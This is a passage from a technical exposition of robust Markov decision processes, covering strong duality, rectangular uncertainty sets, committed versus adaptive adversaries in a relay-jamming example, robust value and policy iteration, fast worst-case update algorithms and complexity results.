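The obvious way to prove strong duality would be to apply a minimax theorem to the whole return. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) states a version of Sion's theorem that lets the two players swap order if both choose from convex sets, at least one of these sets is compact, and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's.

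The return over several steps can violate the last condition. Suppose a message must pass through two hops, and the attacker sets their success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately. The message arrives with probability $p_1p_2$. Blocking only the first hop gives 0, and so does blocking only the second, but the average of these two kernels, $(1/2,1/2)$, gives 1/4. The arrival probability is therefore not convex in $(p_1,p_2)$, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

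A single step does not have this problem. Fix a number $v(s')$ for what each next state is worth. The value of the step from state $s$ is then

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

This objective is linear in the agent's probabilities for a fixed kernel and in the attacker's probabilities for a fixed policy. Both players choose from convex compact sets, so the minimax theorem applies in each state for any $v$.

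The argument then builds the long-run result from these single steps:

1. The worst-case values $v^*$ solve a recursion, in which the value of each state is the best worst-case value of one step when $v^*$ gives the worth of the next states. Discounting ensures that there is only one solution.
2. Since the order of the players can be swapped for any $v$, the recursion in which the attacker moves first has the same solution.
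3. State rectangularity lets the attacker combine its choices in the separate states into one kernel $P^*$ that belongs to $\mathcal P$. The agent can always combine its own choices into a stationary policy.
4. Against $P^*$, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose optimal value is $v^*$. No policy can do better there, including one that remembers everything.

For state-action rectangular sets, the theorem holds even without convexity, and the agent does not need to randomise. The attacker can minimise the value of each action separately, so its best choice does not depend on how the agent mixes them. Mixing only averages these worst-case values, and the average can't exceed the highest of them.

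### When adapting gains the attacker nothing

If the credal set is compact and state-action rectangular, an adaptive attacker that sees the action can't lower the guaranteed value below what a committed attacker achieves. The same is true of an adaptive attacker that moves before the action is taken if the set is compact, convex and state rectangular.

Once the agent has fixed a stationary policy, the attacker faces an MDP of its own. The states are the same, the attacker's actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal P_s$ (or of $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, if it sees the action), and its rewards are the agent's losses. An MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so the attacker can make the same choice every time it returns to a state without losing anything. An attacker that must commit to one choice per state can therefore do as much harm as one that can choose again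 at each visit.

A policy can still do better against one kind of attacker than the other. Suppose the jammer game repeats and, as in the two-action example in the first section, a delivered message yields a reward of 1 one step after the choice, and the sender needs another step to return to the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, delivering every message is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)\approx4.74$, and tossing a coin every round is worth half as much, about 2.37.

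Consider a sender that tosses a coin only in the first round. If the message arrives, the sender stays with that relay forever. If not, it switches permanently to the other one. Against a committed attacker, each later message arrives with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2. This policy therefore also guarantees 2.37, and it earns more whenever $p$ is not 1/2. At $p=0.8$, it earns about 3.06.

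Against an adaptive attacker, the same policy earns only its first-round reward, which is worth $0.9\cdot 0.5=0.45$, because the attacker sees which relay the sender has settled on and jams it from then on. Tossing a coin every round still earns 2.37. If the sender does not know whether the jammer can move, tossing a coin is the safe choice, but the sender gives up what it could have learned about a jammer that stays put.

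### What convexity adds to the attacker's power

Suppose the jammer has only two possible positions, so that $p$ is either 0 or 1, and the attacker must commit to one of them. This is the two-action example again, where learning from the first observation raises the guarantee from 2.37 to

$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more, since the sender has to choose blindly in the first round. Strong duality also fails, because a sender that knew the attacker's choice in advance would get 4.74, more than any policy can guarantee without that knowledge.

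Taking the convex hull removes this gain because it adds the kernel with $p=1/2$. Grand-Clément shows that, for any compact state-rectangular set, taking the hull does not change the best guarantee among stationary policies. The hull can therefore lower the best guarantee only for agents that use memory.

| Attacker | Possible $p$ | Guaranteed value | Policy that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, sees the chosen relay | 0 or 1, or anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | any |
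| Adaptive, acts before the choice | 0 or 1, or anything from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | toss a coin every round |
| Committed | anything from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | toss a coin every round |
| Committed | 0 or 1 | 4.29 | toss once, then use the relay that works |

The hull is appropriate only if the attacker can randomise separately for each message. The kernel with $p=1/2$ describes a device that does this by picking a relay at random each time. An attacker can commit to such a device in advance, so even a committed attacker may have the whole hull available. If the attacker can only toss a coin once and fix the jammer permanently to one relay, the learning sender still earns 4.29, and a convex credal set understates what the agent can secure.

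An adaptive attacker can reposition the jammer for every message, so two positions, without the hull, are enough to limit the sender to 2.37.

### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

The jammer example is a small zero-sum stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In such a game, two players with opposite interests act in a shared state, and their actions together determine the payoff and the distribution of the next state.

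State-action rectangular problems correspond to games in which the players take turns. In state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$, which leads to an intermediate state $(s,a)$. There the attacker picks a distribution from $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, and the next state is drawn from it. In the original relay example, the sender chooses whether to send directly or through the relay. If it uses the relay, the attacker then picks a distribution from the relay's credal set. Each step of the original problem takes two moves in the game, so the discount factor is $\sqrt\gamma$ per move, and the rewards are rescaled to compensate.

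State-rectangular problems with convex sets correspond to simultaneous-move games. The agent picks an action and the attacker picks a member of $\mathcal P_s$, each without seeing the other's choice.

Grand-Clément points out two differences between stochastic games and robust MDPs. First, players in a stochastic game may randomise, so the attacker could draw its kernel from a distribution over $\mathcal P_s$. Only the average of that distribution affects a single step, and if $\mathcal P_s$ is convex, the attacker could have picked that average directly. Second, players in a stochastic game see each other's past moves, so the sender would learn the exact $p$ that the attacker chose for each earlier message. In a robust MDP, the sender sees only whether each message arrived.

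With discounting and the conditions above, neither difference changes the value, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state (or, for an attacker that sees the action, on the current state and action). This can change with other objectives, such as long-run average reward, where players in simultaneous-move games may need strategies that depend on the history, including the opponent's past moves. A committed attacker in a robust MDP cannot use such a strategy, so theorems about these games don't carry over directly.

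Li and Shapiro start instead from what they call the game formulation, in which the attacker is adaptive. They note that most of the literature has studied the static formulation, in which the attacker is committed. In their game, the two players choose simultaneously in each state. They first derive the recursion for this game, then give a condition under which the static problem is equivalent to it, which the standard rectangular sets satisfy. Rectangularity matters so much for a committed attacker because it makes a problem with one choice at the start behave like a game with a new choice at every step.

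### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Many papers write down a maximin problem and a recursion without discussing what the controller and the attacker each know. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) criticises papers for often adopting one formulation throughout, with little discussion of the modelling assumptions behind it or of the alternatives. A practitioner then can't tell whether an algorithm's guarantee applies to their problem.

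They let each player's choices depend on the full history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. An attacker restricted to the current state is called committed. They combine the nine resulting pairings with different assumptions about rectangularity, convexity and whether the agent can randomise, and check whether the usual recursion gives the correct value in each of the 36 cases.

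The recursion holds in 31 cases and fails in five. It holds for every pairing when the set is state-action rectangular, and also when the set is convex and state rectangular and the agent can randomise. In the five cases where it fails, the agent's choices can depend on more information than the attacker's. According to Wang and colleagues, it fails because the agent can learn something about the worst-case attacker over time and exploit it, while the recursion treats every step as if the agent had learned nothing.

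Some of the failures occur even with convex sets if the agent can't randomise. This restriction is realistic in healthcare, for example, where Grand-Clément notes that it may be hard to explain why a random number generator helped to choose a treatment. In the repeated jammer game, a sender that always uses the same relay guarantees 0, which is also the recursion's value for a sender that can't randomise. But a sender that alternates between the relays on a fixed schedule guarantees about 2.12 against a committed attacker, since the jammer can't block both. The schedule doesn't help against an adaptive attacker, which can follow it too.

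The right model depends on what the attacker represents. According to Wang and colleagues, a committed attacker suits a real environment that is an MDP and differs from the training simulator only in its transition probabilities. An attacker that adapts to the history suits an environment with hidden variables, because the environment's behaviour will seem to the agent to depend on the past.

For an agent that remembers the past and faces a committed attacker, they also propose a policy based on standard learning algorithms, which becomes nearly optimal as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. The jammer with two positions shows why a longer horizon helps. The sender loses half a message's reward by choosing blindly once, then does as well as if it had known the jammer's position from the start. It gets about 90% of the value it would have with that knowledge at $\gamma=0.9$, and about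 99% at $\gamma=0.99$.

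## Computing a policy that is best in the worst case

If the attacker can choose separately for each state and action, an algorithm can find the guaranteed value by solving many small problems, each covering a single step. A stationary deterministic policy is enough in this case, so the result is one action per state.

### The robust Bellman operator

Let $v$ be any estimate of the values of the states, however poor. The robust Bellman operator $T$ turns it into a new estimate:

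$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in K(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

For each action, the inner minimum gives the agent's expected value under the worst distribution. The outer maximum selects the action with the best worst case. The ordinary Bellman operator for MDPs has the same form, with a plain expectation in place of the lower expectation. The guaranteed values $v^*$ are the only solution of $v=Tv$.

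There is only one solution because $T$ is a contraction, which means that it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $D$ in every state. For every distribution $p$,

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma w(s')\big)+\gamma D,$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. The inequality still holds after taking the minimum over $p$ on both sides, and then the maximum over $a$, so $(Tv)(s)\le (Tw)(s)+\gamma D$. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the same bound in the other direction. The new estimates therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$, and applying $T$ again and again leads to $v^*$ from any starting point.

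This proof does not require the attacker's choices in different states to be independent. If a modeller splits a linked uncertainty set into separate credal sets, the iteration still converges, but possibly to less than the guaranteed value.

### Value iteration and when to stop

Robust value iteration starts from any $v_0$ and repeats $v_{t+1}=Tv_t$. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Since $v^*$ is unknown, a stopping rule has to rely on the change between rounds. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute entry,

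$$\|v^*-v_t\|\le\|Tv^*-Tv_t\|+\|Tv_t-v_t\|\le\gamma\|v^*-v_t\|+\|v_{t+1}-v_t\|.$$

Once the change is at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the estimate $v_t$ is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the guaranteed values. Grand-Clément shows that this happens after at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\|v_1-v_0\|}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1$$

rounds. He also bounds the loss from acting on an imperfect estimate. If $v_t$ is within $\epsilon$, the policy that picks the maximising action in $Tv_t$ falls short of the optimum by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

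### Solving the relay example

In the relay example, the step that delivers the message earns a reward of 1. The process ends at "delivered" or "lost", so only the value $v$ of the start state is unknown. A retry has value $0.9v$, so sending directly has value $0.5+0.3\cdot0.9v$.

For the relay, the attacker has 0.3 of the probability to place. It puts the 0.2 that the cap allows on lost and the remaining 0.1 on retry, because a retry is worth less to the sender than a delivery. The worst distribution is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, and the relay gives $0.6+0.2\cdot0.9v$. Starting from $v_0=0$, value iteration runs as follows:

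| Round | Value of a retry | Direct | Relay, worst case | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.662 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Limit | 0.659 | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

The limit solves $v=0.6+0.18v$, so $v=0.6/0.82\approx0.732$. A sender that always sends directly gets $0.5/0.73\approx0.685$. The entry 0.698 in the last row is higher because it is the value of sending directly once and using the relay after a retry. The sender should use the relay, even though an attacker controls three of its ten machines.

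Checking the four corners of the credal set confirms the result. A sender that always uses the relay gets 0.989 if the attacker delivers everything and 0.938 if the attacker delays everything. If the attacker loses as much as it can, the sender gets 0.769 when the attacker delivers the rest and 0.732 when the attacker delays the rest.

Without the cap, the attacker puts all of its 0.3 on lost. The worst distribution becomes $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$ and the relay is worth only $0.6/0.91\approx0.659$, so direct sending is better at 0.685. The choice between them therefore depends on the one machine whose backups the attacker can't delete. With a cap of $c$ between 0 and 0.3, the relay is worth $0.6/(0.64+0.9c)$, which equals the value of direct sending at $c\approx0.262$. To choose the relay, the modeller only needs to know that the cap is below this figure.

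The uncapped case also shows that stopping too early can lead to the wrong choice. In the first round, a retry is worth nothing, so the relay looks better, at 0.6 against 0.5 for direct sending. In the second round, direct sending leads with 0.662 against 0.654.

With the cap, the iteration converges much faster than the general bound guarantees. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 64 rounds, but the change from $v_4$ to $v_5$ is 0.0006, which already satisfies the stopping rule. The process returns to the start with probability 0.2, so each round multiplies the error by 0.18 instead of 0.9.

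The general bound on the policy's loss is also weak here, at 0.18. The iteration started from zero and no reward is negative, so the estimates never fall, and this gives a better bound. The policy that attains the maximum in $Tv_t$ guarantees at least $v_{t+1}$, and no policy can guarantee more than $v_{t+1}$ plus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change. After five rounds, the relay therefore guarantees at least 0.7315, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.738.

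### A finite number of steps

With a horizon of $H$ steps, the computation runs backwards from the end. Set $V_{H+1}(s)=0$ for every state and compute, for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$,

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in K(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

In a model with losses $L(s,a)$ instead of rewards, the recursion is

$$C_h(s)=\min_a\Big[L(s,a)+\max_{p\in K(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')C_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

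with $C_{H+1}(s)=0$. The immediate loss $L(s,a)$ has to appear at every step. A recursion that passed back only the expected cost of the next state would ignore every loss before the last step.

The best action may now depend on the number of attempts left. Suppose the relay has no cap, there is no discounting, and the sender has three attempts. On the last attempt a retry has no value, so the relay is better, at 0.6 against 0.5 for sending directly. On the second attempt a retry is worth 0.6, so sending directly gives $0.5+0.3\cdot0.6=0.68$ and the relay gives $0.6+0.1\cdot0.6=0.66$. Sending directly is also better on the first attempt, at 0.704 against 0.668. The sender should therefore send directly on the first two attempts and use the relay on the last.

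With a finite horizon, it also matters again whether the attacker can change its choice between steps. The PRISM slides describe a task in which the agent must reach a goal on exactly the second step. Taking action $a$ twice succeeds with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, where the attacker chooses $p_1$ and $p_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. An adaptive attacker picks $p_1=0.4$ and $p_2=0.6$, which reduces the probability to 0.16. A committed attacker must use the same number both times, so the probability is at least $0.4\cdot0.6=0.24$. Taking action $b$ twice succeeds with probability 0.2 against either attacker. The backward recursion chooses $b$, which is correct against the adaptive attacker. Against the committed attacker, 0.2 is still a valid guarantee, but $a$ would guarantee 0.24.

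### Finding the worst distribution

Almost all of the computation goes into the inner minimum. Let $z(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ be what the agent gets if $s'$ comes next, and let $n$ be the number of possible successors. The inner minimum is the smallest value of $\sum_{s'}p(s')z(s')$ over all $p$ in the credal set, and the best way to compute it depends on how the modeller specified the set.

For **contamination** sets, the closed form for the lower expectation applies directly, and the attacker puts all of $\epsilon$ on the successor with the lowest $z$. In the second round of the uncapped relay, this gives $0.6\cdot1+0.1\cdot0.54+0.3\cdot0=0.654$. The calculation takes about $n$ operations, as in an ordinary MDP. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the attacker may send the process to any state, the attacker's part depends only on the lowest entry of $v$,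 which the program can look up once per round for all states and actions. When mass is assigned to sets of successors, the calculation is similar, with one minimum per set.

**Intervals.** The sort-and-fill method has four steps:

1. Give every successor its lower bound.
2. Compute the remaining probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds.
3. Sort the successors by $z$, worst first.
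4. Go down the list and raise each successor to its upper bound until the remaining probability runs out.

For the relay, the lower bounds are $(0.6, 0.1, 0)$, which leaves 0.3 of the probability to assign. Lost comes first in the order and takes 0.2, its upper bound. Retry comes next and takes the last 0.1. This distribution minimizes the expected value, because any other distribution in the set has some mass on a better successor that could move to a worse one still below its upper bound. Sorting takes most of the running time, which is $O(n\log n)$.

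The same method works for $L_\infty$ balls, which restrict each probability to within $\delta$ of its nominal value $\hat p(s')$, that is, to the interval $[\hat p(s')-\delta,\hat p(s')+\delta]$, cut off at 0 and 1.

When the credal sets are polytopes defined by general linear constraints, value iteration has to solve a linear program for every state and action in every round. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as $O(n^{3.5}L)$, where $L$ is the number of bits in the input.

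If someone has already listed the corners, the program can try each one, but the list can be very long. Suppose there are $n$ successors, where $n$ is even, and each has a probability between 0 and $2/n$. Each choice of half the successors to receive $2/n$ gives a corner, so 20 successors give 184,756 corners. Sort-and-fill only has to sort 20 numbers.

Suppose the relay's attacker must delay at least two messages for each one it drops. The linear program's solution is then $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the relay's value is $0.6/0.73\approx0.822$. In this example, intervals that enclose the set give the same worst distribution, so the sender can use the simpler description without changing the worst-case value. A modeller can often check this by solving the interval version first and testing whether its worst distribution satisfies the constraints that the intervals left out.

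When the credal set is an $L_1$ ball, its radius is the attacker's budget, which limits how much probability the attacker can move to the least valuable successor. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann give an example in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018) with four successors, whose values are $z=(4,3,2,1)$ and whose nominal probabilities are $(0.2,0.3,0.4,0.1)$. The nominal expectation is 2.6. Moving 0.2 from the first successor to the last uses a budget of 0.4 and lowers the expectation to 2.0. With a budget of 1.0, the attacker can also move the second successor's 0.3 to the last, which lowers the expectation to 1.4.

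They extend the method to weighted $L_1$ distances, in which moving a unit of mass from $i$ to $j$ uses $w_i+w_j$ of the budget. Moving mass to the worst successor is then not always the attacker's best choice. In their second example, $z=(2.9,0.9,1.5,0)$ and the weights are $(1,1,2,2)$. Moving a unit of mass from the first successor to the second lowers the expectation by 2 and uses 2 units of budget, while moving it to the fourth lowers the expectation by 2.9 and uses 3. The attacker starts with the second successor because this lowers the expectation more per unit of budget.

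The algorithm starts with a budget of zero and tracks the worst-case distribution as the budget grows. At each budget, it moves probability from one state to another, and this pair of states changes only at a limited number of budgets. For plain $L_1$ balls, an update takes $O(n\log n)$ operations per action. In the reported experiments, the new methods ran more than 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, on small problems, and the gap grew with problem size.

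### When the attacker's choices within a state are linked

For state-rectangular sets, the agent can no longer compute a worst case for each action and take the maximum. It has to choose a probability for each action while the attacker chooses all the distributions in that state together:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

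Suppose a sender has one message and two relays, which normally deliver with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Before the sender chooses, the attacker may reduce the two probabilities by a total of 0.3. If the sender always picks the 0.9 relay, the attacker can apply the whole reduction to that relay, and the message is delivered with probability 0.6. If the sender tosses a fair coin, the delivery probability is 0.85 without an attack. Each relay is used half the time, so the attack lowers this by 0.15 to 0.7, however the attacker divides the reduction. Separate credal sets for the two relays would let the attacker reduce each probability by 0.3, and the sender could then guarantee a delivery probability of only 0.6.

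The sender can get at most 0.7 because the attacker can hold it to that value. To hold the sender to a value $u$, the attacker has to lower the value of every action to $u$ or below. For $u=0.7$, this takes 0.2 on the first relay and 0.1 on the second, which is exactly the attacker's budget. The budget is too small for any lower $u$.

This gives a fast method whenever the attacker divides a budget among the actions. We can guess $u$, add up the budget each action would require, and raise or lower the guess depending on whether the total fits. Ho and colleagues combine this bisection with their $L_1$ method, which already computes how far each action's value falls for every possible budget. With $S$ successors and $A$ actions, their algorithm needs $O(SA\log(SA))$ operations per state, only slightly more than for state-action rectangular sets.

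If $\mathcal P_s$ is a polytope, linear programming duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, and the update at each state becomes a single larger linear program. For other convex sets, Grand-Clément recommends general methods for saddle-point problems, such as mirror descent. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even for very simple sets, so in practice the computed policy is only approximately optimal.

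| Credal set | Method | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | closed form | $O(n)$ per action |
| Mass on sets of successors | one minimum per set | total size of the sets, per action |
| Intervals, $L_\infty$ ball | sort and fill | $O(n\log n)$ per action |
| $L_1$ ball | move mass to the worst successor | $O(n\log n)$ per action |
| Polytope with $k$ listed corners | try each corner | $O(kn)$ per action |
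| Polytope from inequalities | linear program | about $n^{3.5}$ times the input's bit length, per action |
| $L_1$ budget that $A$ actions share | bisection | $O(nA\log(nA))$ per state |

### Policy iteration

Value iteration improves an estimate of the values, while policy iteration improves a policy directly. It starts from any policy and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the policy's value against its worst kernel.
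2. In each state, switch to an action that attains the maximum in $Tv$, where $v$ is the value just computed. Keep the old action if it is among the best.

If the second step doesn't change the policy, the policy is optimal. In the relay example, suppose the sender starts by always sending directly, which has a worst-case value of 0.685. Using the relay once and then returning to direct sending would give $0.6+0.18\cdot0.685\approx0.723$, so the sender switches to the relay. Always using the relay has a worst-case value of 0.732. Sending directly once and then returning to the relay would give only 0.698, so the algorithm stops after evaluating two policies.

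For state-action rectangular sets, the algorithm always ends, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each new one is better than the last. Its error also shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ each round, as in value iteration. Each round takes more computation, though, because the first step solves the attacker's own MDP. An algorithm can save time by evaluating the early policies only roughly. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann report in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that their scheme, with fast $L_1$ updates, was many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a linear programming solver.

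An ordinary MDP can also be written as a single linear program whose size is proportional to the numbers of states and actions. This approach works less well for robust MDPs, because the robust operator takes a maximum of minima and is generally neither convex nor concave in $v$. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for state-action rectangular credal sets that are polytopes, but the program needs a copy of the value function for every deterministic policy, which means more than a million copies with 20 states and two actions.

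### Solving the game without building it

A state-action rectangular robust MDP is equivalent to a turn-based stochastic game, so existing game solvers can in principle handle it. The obvious translation gives the attacker one move for each corner of a credal set, so the rapid growth in corners described above makes the game large. For a set with a round boundary, such as an $L_2$ ball, the attacker has infinitely many moves.

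Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use theorems about the game without constructing it. Their program runs value iteration directly on the robust MDP and calls one of the inner methods whenever the attacker moves. They show that computing the attacker's move takes polynomial time for $L_p$ balls and for polytopes given by either corners or inequalities.

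Much of their work concerns objectives without discounting, such as total reward or long-run average reward. For these objectives, a small change between rounds no longer means that the estimate is accurate. In the earlier example of an agent that keeps trying to reach a goal, suppose the goal is worth 1 and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The true value is 1, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to just 0.001. A program that stops when the change drops below 0.01 would return 0.001.

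The remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound on the value together and stop when they are close. The lower bound rises to the true value, but the upper bound can get stuck above it. For example, if the agent can stay in a state forever without reward and the current upper bound there is 5, staying appears to be worth 5, even though it earns nothing. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore merge each group of states in which the agent can circle without reward into one state and remove the moves within the group.

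The merging step assumes that the attacker can change the probabilities of successors but not which successors are possible. The relay violates this assumption because the attacker can make the probability of loss either zero or positive. This doesn't matter for discounted problems, where the simple stopping rule already works. Other methods give reliable bounds for polytopes that violate the assumption, but for some objectives the program may have to enumerate the possible sets of successors, which can take exponential time.

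Their paper, presented at AAAI in 2025, reports that a Java prototype solved robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute, using an ordinary AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 16 GB of memory. It also reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over existing tools. These speedups are easiest to explain when the competing approach builds the whole game. For intervals, the prototype's inner step is the same sorting method that other tools use, so any speedup in that case must come from the rest of the program.

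Several tools support interval MDPs, including the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm. PRISM computes total rewards and the probability of reaching a target. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, computes reachability and discounted rewards and focuses on parallel computation. Meggendorfer and colleagues criticise PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl for stopping rules that don't guarantee the accuracy of the result. Their prototype accepts interval models in PRISM's language, as well as linear constraints and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ balls.

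### How hard the exact problem is

Value iteration can approximate the guaranteed value to any chosen accuracy. For a fixed discount factor, it does so quickly if the inner step is fast. Computing the value exactly is harder, and several results from 2026 clarify how much harder.

Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for state-action rectangular $L_\infty$ sets if the discount factor is a fixed constant. This means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. An earlier paper had claimed a polynomial bound using a theorem about stochastic games, but Asadi and colleagues point out that its argument fails because translating the problem into a game can produce exponentially many moves.

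Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, separates the agent's problem from the attacker's. For any compact state-action rectangular set, policy iteration for the agent takes a strongly polynomial number of operations, not counting the work of computing each policy's exact worst-case value. Asadi shows that policy iteration for the attacker computes this value in strongly polynomial time for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets, and proves hardness results for other $L_p$ sets. The hardness results concern exact values, so they don't rule out approximating the solution for an $L_2$ ball.

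*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that when the discount factor is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1, the discounted robust problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game. In a parity game, two players move a token around a finite graph forever, and the winner depends on which of the numbers on its nodes keep recurring. Researchers have found algorithms for parity games that run in almost polynomial time, but none known to run in polynomial time. The paper also shows that the state-action rectangular problem is in NP, so a solution has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently.

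The two results are compatible because the reduction from parity games needs discount factors that approach 1 as the graph grows. The reduction therefore doesn't affect the relay problem at $\gamma=0.9$. When the planning horizon is very long, though, the number of rounds, which grows roughly with $1/(1-\gamma)$, may become the main contributor to computing time.

Similar limits apply to objectives that concern an entire infinite run, such as visiting one state infinitely often while avoiding another. *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that the robust problem for parity objectives is in both NP and coNP, like the corresponding problem for stochastic games. It is therefore not NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, but a polynomial-time algorithm would be a breakthrough for games as well. The paper's algorithms avoid listing a polytope's corners by using linear programs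 that work with its inequalities.

An agent's objective may also depend on more than its average reward, such as the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves an equivalence between robust problems and games that preserves the whole distribution of rewards, including for agents that can't fully observe the state. Complexity results for games therefore carry over to robust problems with such objectives. The equivalence requires state-action rectangular sets, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to other sets.

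## When the attacker's choices in different states are linked

A sender can pass a message through two relays in series. Each relay forwards it with probability 0.9, or 0.6 if compromised, and the attacker can compromise only one. The sender also has a safe route that delivers with probability 0.5 whatever the attacker does.

If the modeller gives each relay its own credal set, the recursion from the previous section assumes each relay forwards the message with probability 0.6. The message then arrives with probability $0.6\cdot0.6=0.36$, and the sender takes the safe route. But this attacker can't fully compromise both relays. Whichever one it compromises, the message arrives with probability $0.6\cdot0.9=0.54$, so the sender should use the relays. If the attacker split its attack evenly between them, the message would arrive with probability $0.75^2\approx0.56$, which is better for the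 sender.

The mistake happens at the second relay. The recursion needs a single value for "the message has reached the second relay", but the correct value is 0.9 if the attacker used its attack on the first relay and 0.6 if it did not.

The limit helps the sender only if it applies to the whole journey. If the attacker could move its one jammer while the message is in transit, it would jam both relays in turn, and 0.36 would be the correct guarantee. Li and Shapiro show that the recursion holds even for non-rectangular sets in their game, where the attacker may pick a new kernel from the set at every step. The rest of this section covers attackers whose earlier choices limit their later ones.

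### What fails without rectangularity

Grand-Clément gives an example with a convex set in which remembering the past raises the guarantee against a committed attacker, because one number determines the transitions out of two states. Remembering the past did not raise the guarantee in the jammer game with a convex set.

The example amounts to betting on a coin whose bias the attacker sets once. The state is the side that came up last, and the agent bets that the next toss will match it or differ from it. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on "match", 1 for a correct bet on "differ", and −1 for a wrong bet. The best stationary policy bets on "match" with probability 2/3, and its average reward is −1/3 per toss whatever the bias.

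An agent with a memory can bet this way twice and from then on back the side that came up on the first toss. Let $p$ be the probability of heads. The agent backs heads with probability $p$, which loses $(1-p)^2$ per toss, and tails with probability $1-p$, which loses $p^2$ per toss. The average loss is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. At $\gamma=0.9$, this strategy improves the guarantee from $-3.33$ to about $-2.66$.

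Linked choices can also make the best policy depend on where the agent is likely to start. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the attacker sets one number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the agent acts once, in one of two places. In the first, it receives $1-p$ on average whatever it does. In the second, it can pass and receive 0, or take a bet worth $2p-1$ on average.

An agent that knows it will start in the second place should pass, because the attacker would answer the bet with $p=0$. If a fair coin decides where the agent starts, passing guarantees nothing, since the attacker can set $p=1$. Taking the bet half the time then guarantees

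$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. No single policy is optimal for both starting distributions. The bet serves as a hedge, and the agent only needs one if it might have started in the other place.

### Why evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This standard NP-hard problem is to decide whether some route along the edges of a directed graph visits every node exactly once and then returns to its start.

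Each of the graph's $n$ nodes becomes a state. The agent makes no decisions, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the start node and 0 elsewhere. The attacker chooses the probability of moving along each edge. The probabilities of all moves out of a node must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of all moves into it. The second condition links the attacker's choices in different states. The attacker wants to keep the agent away from the start.

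The condition limits how well it can do this. It forces the process to spend equal time, in the long run, at all the nodes it keeps visiting, so the average gap between visits to the start is at most $n$ steps. For a given average gap, discounting makes irregular gaps worth at least as much to the agent as regular ones. The return is therefore at least

$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

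and the attacker can reach this figure only if every gap lasts exactly $n$ steps.

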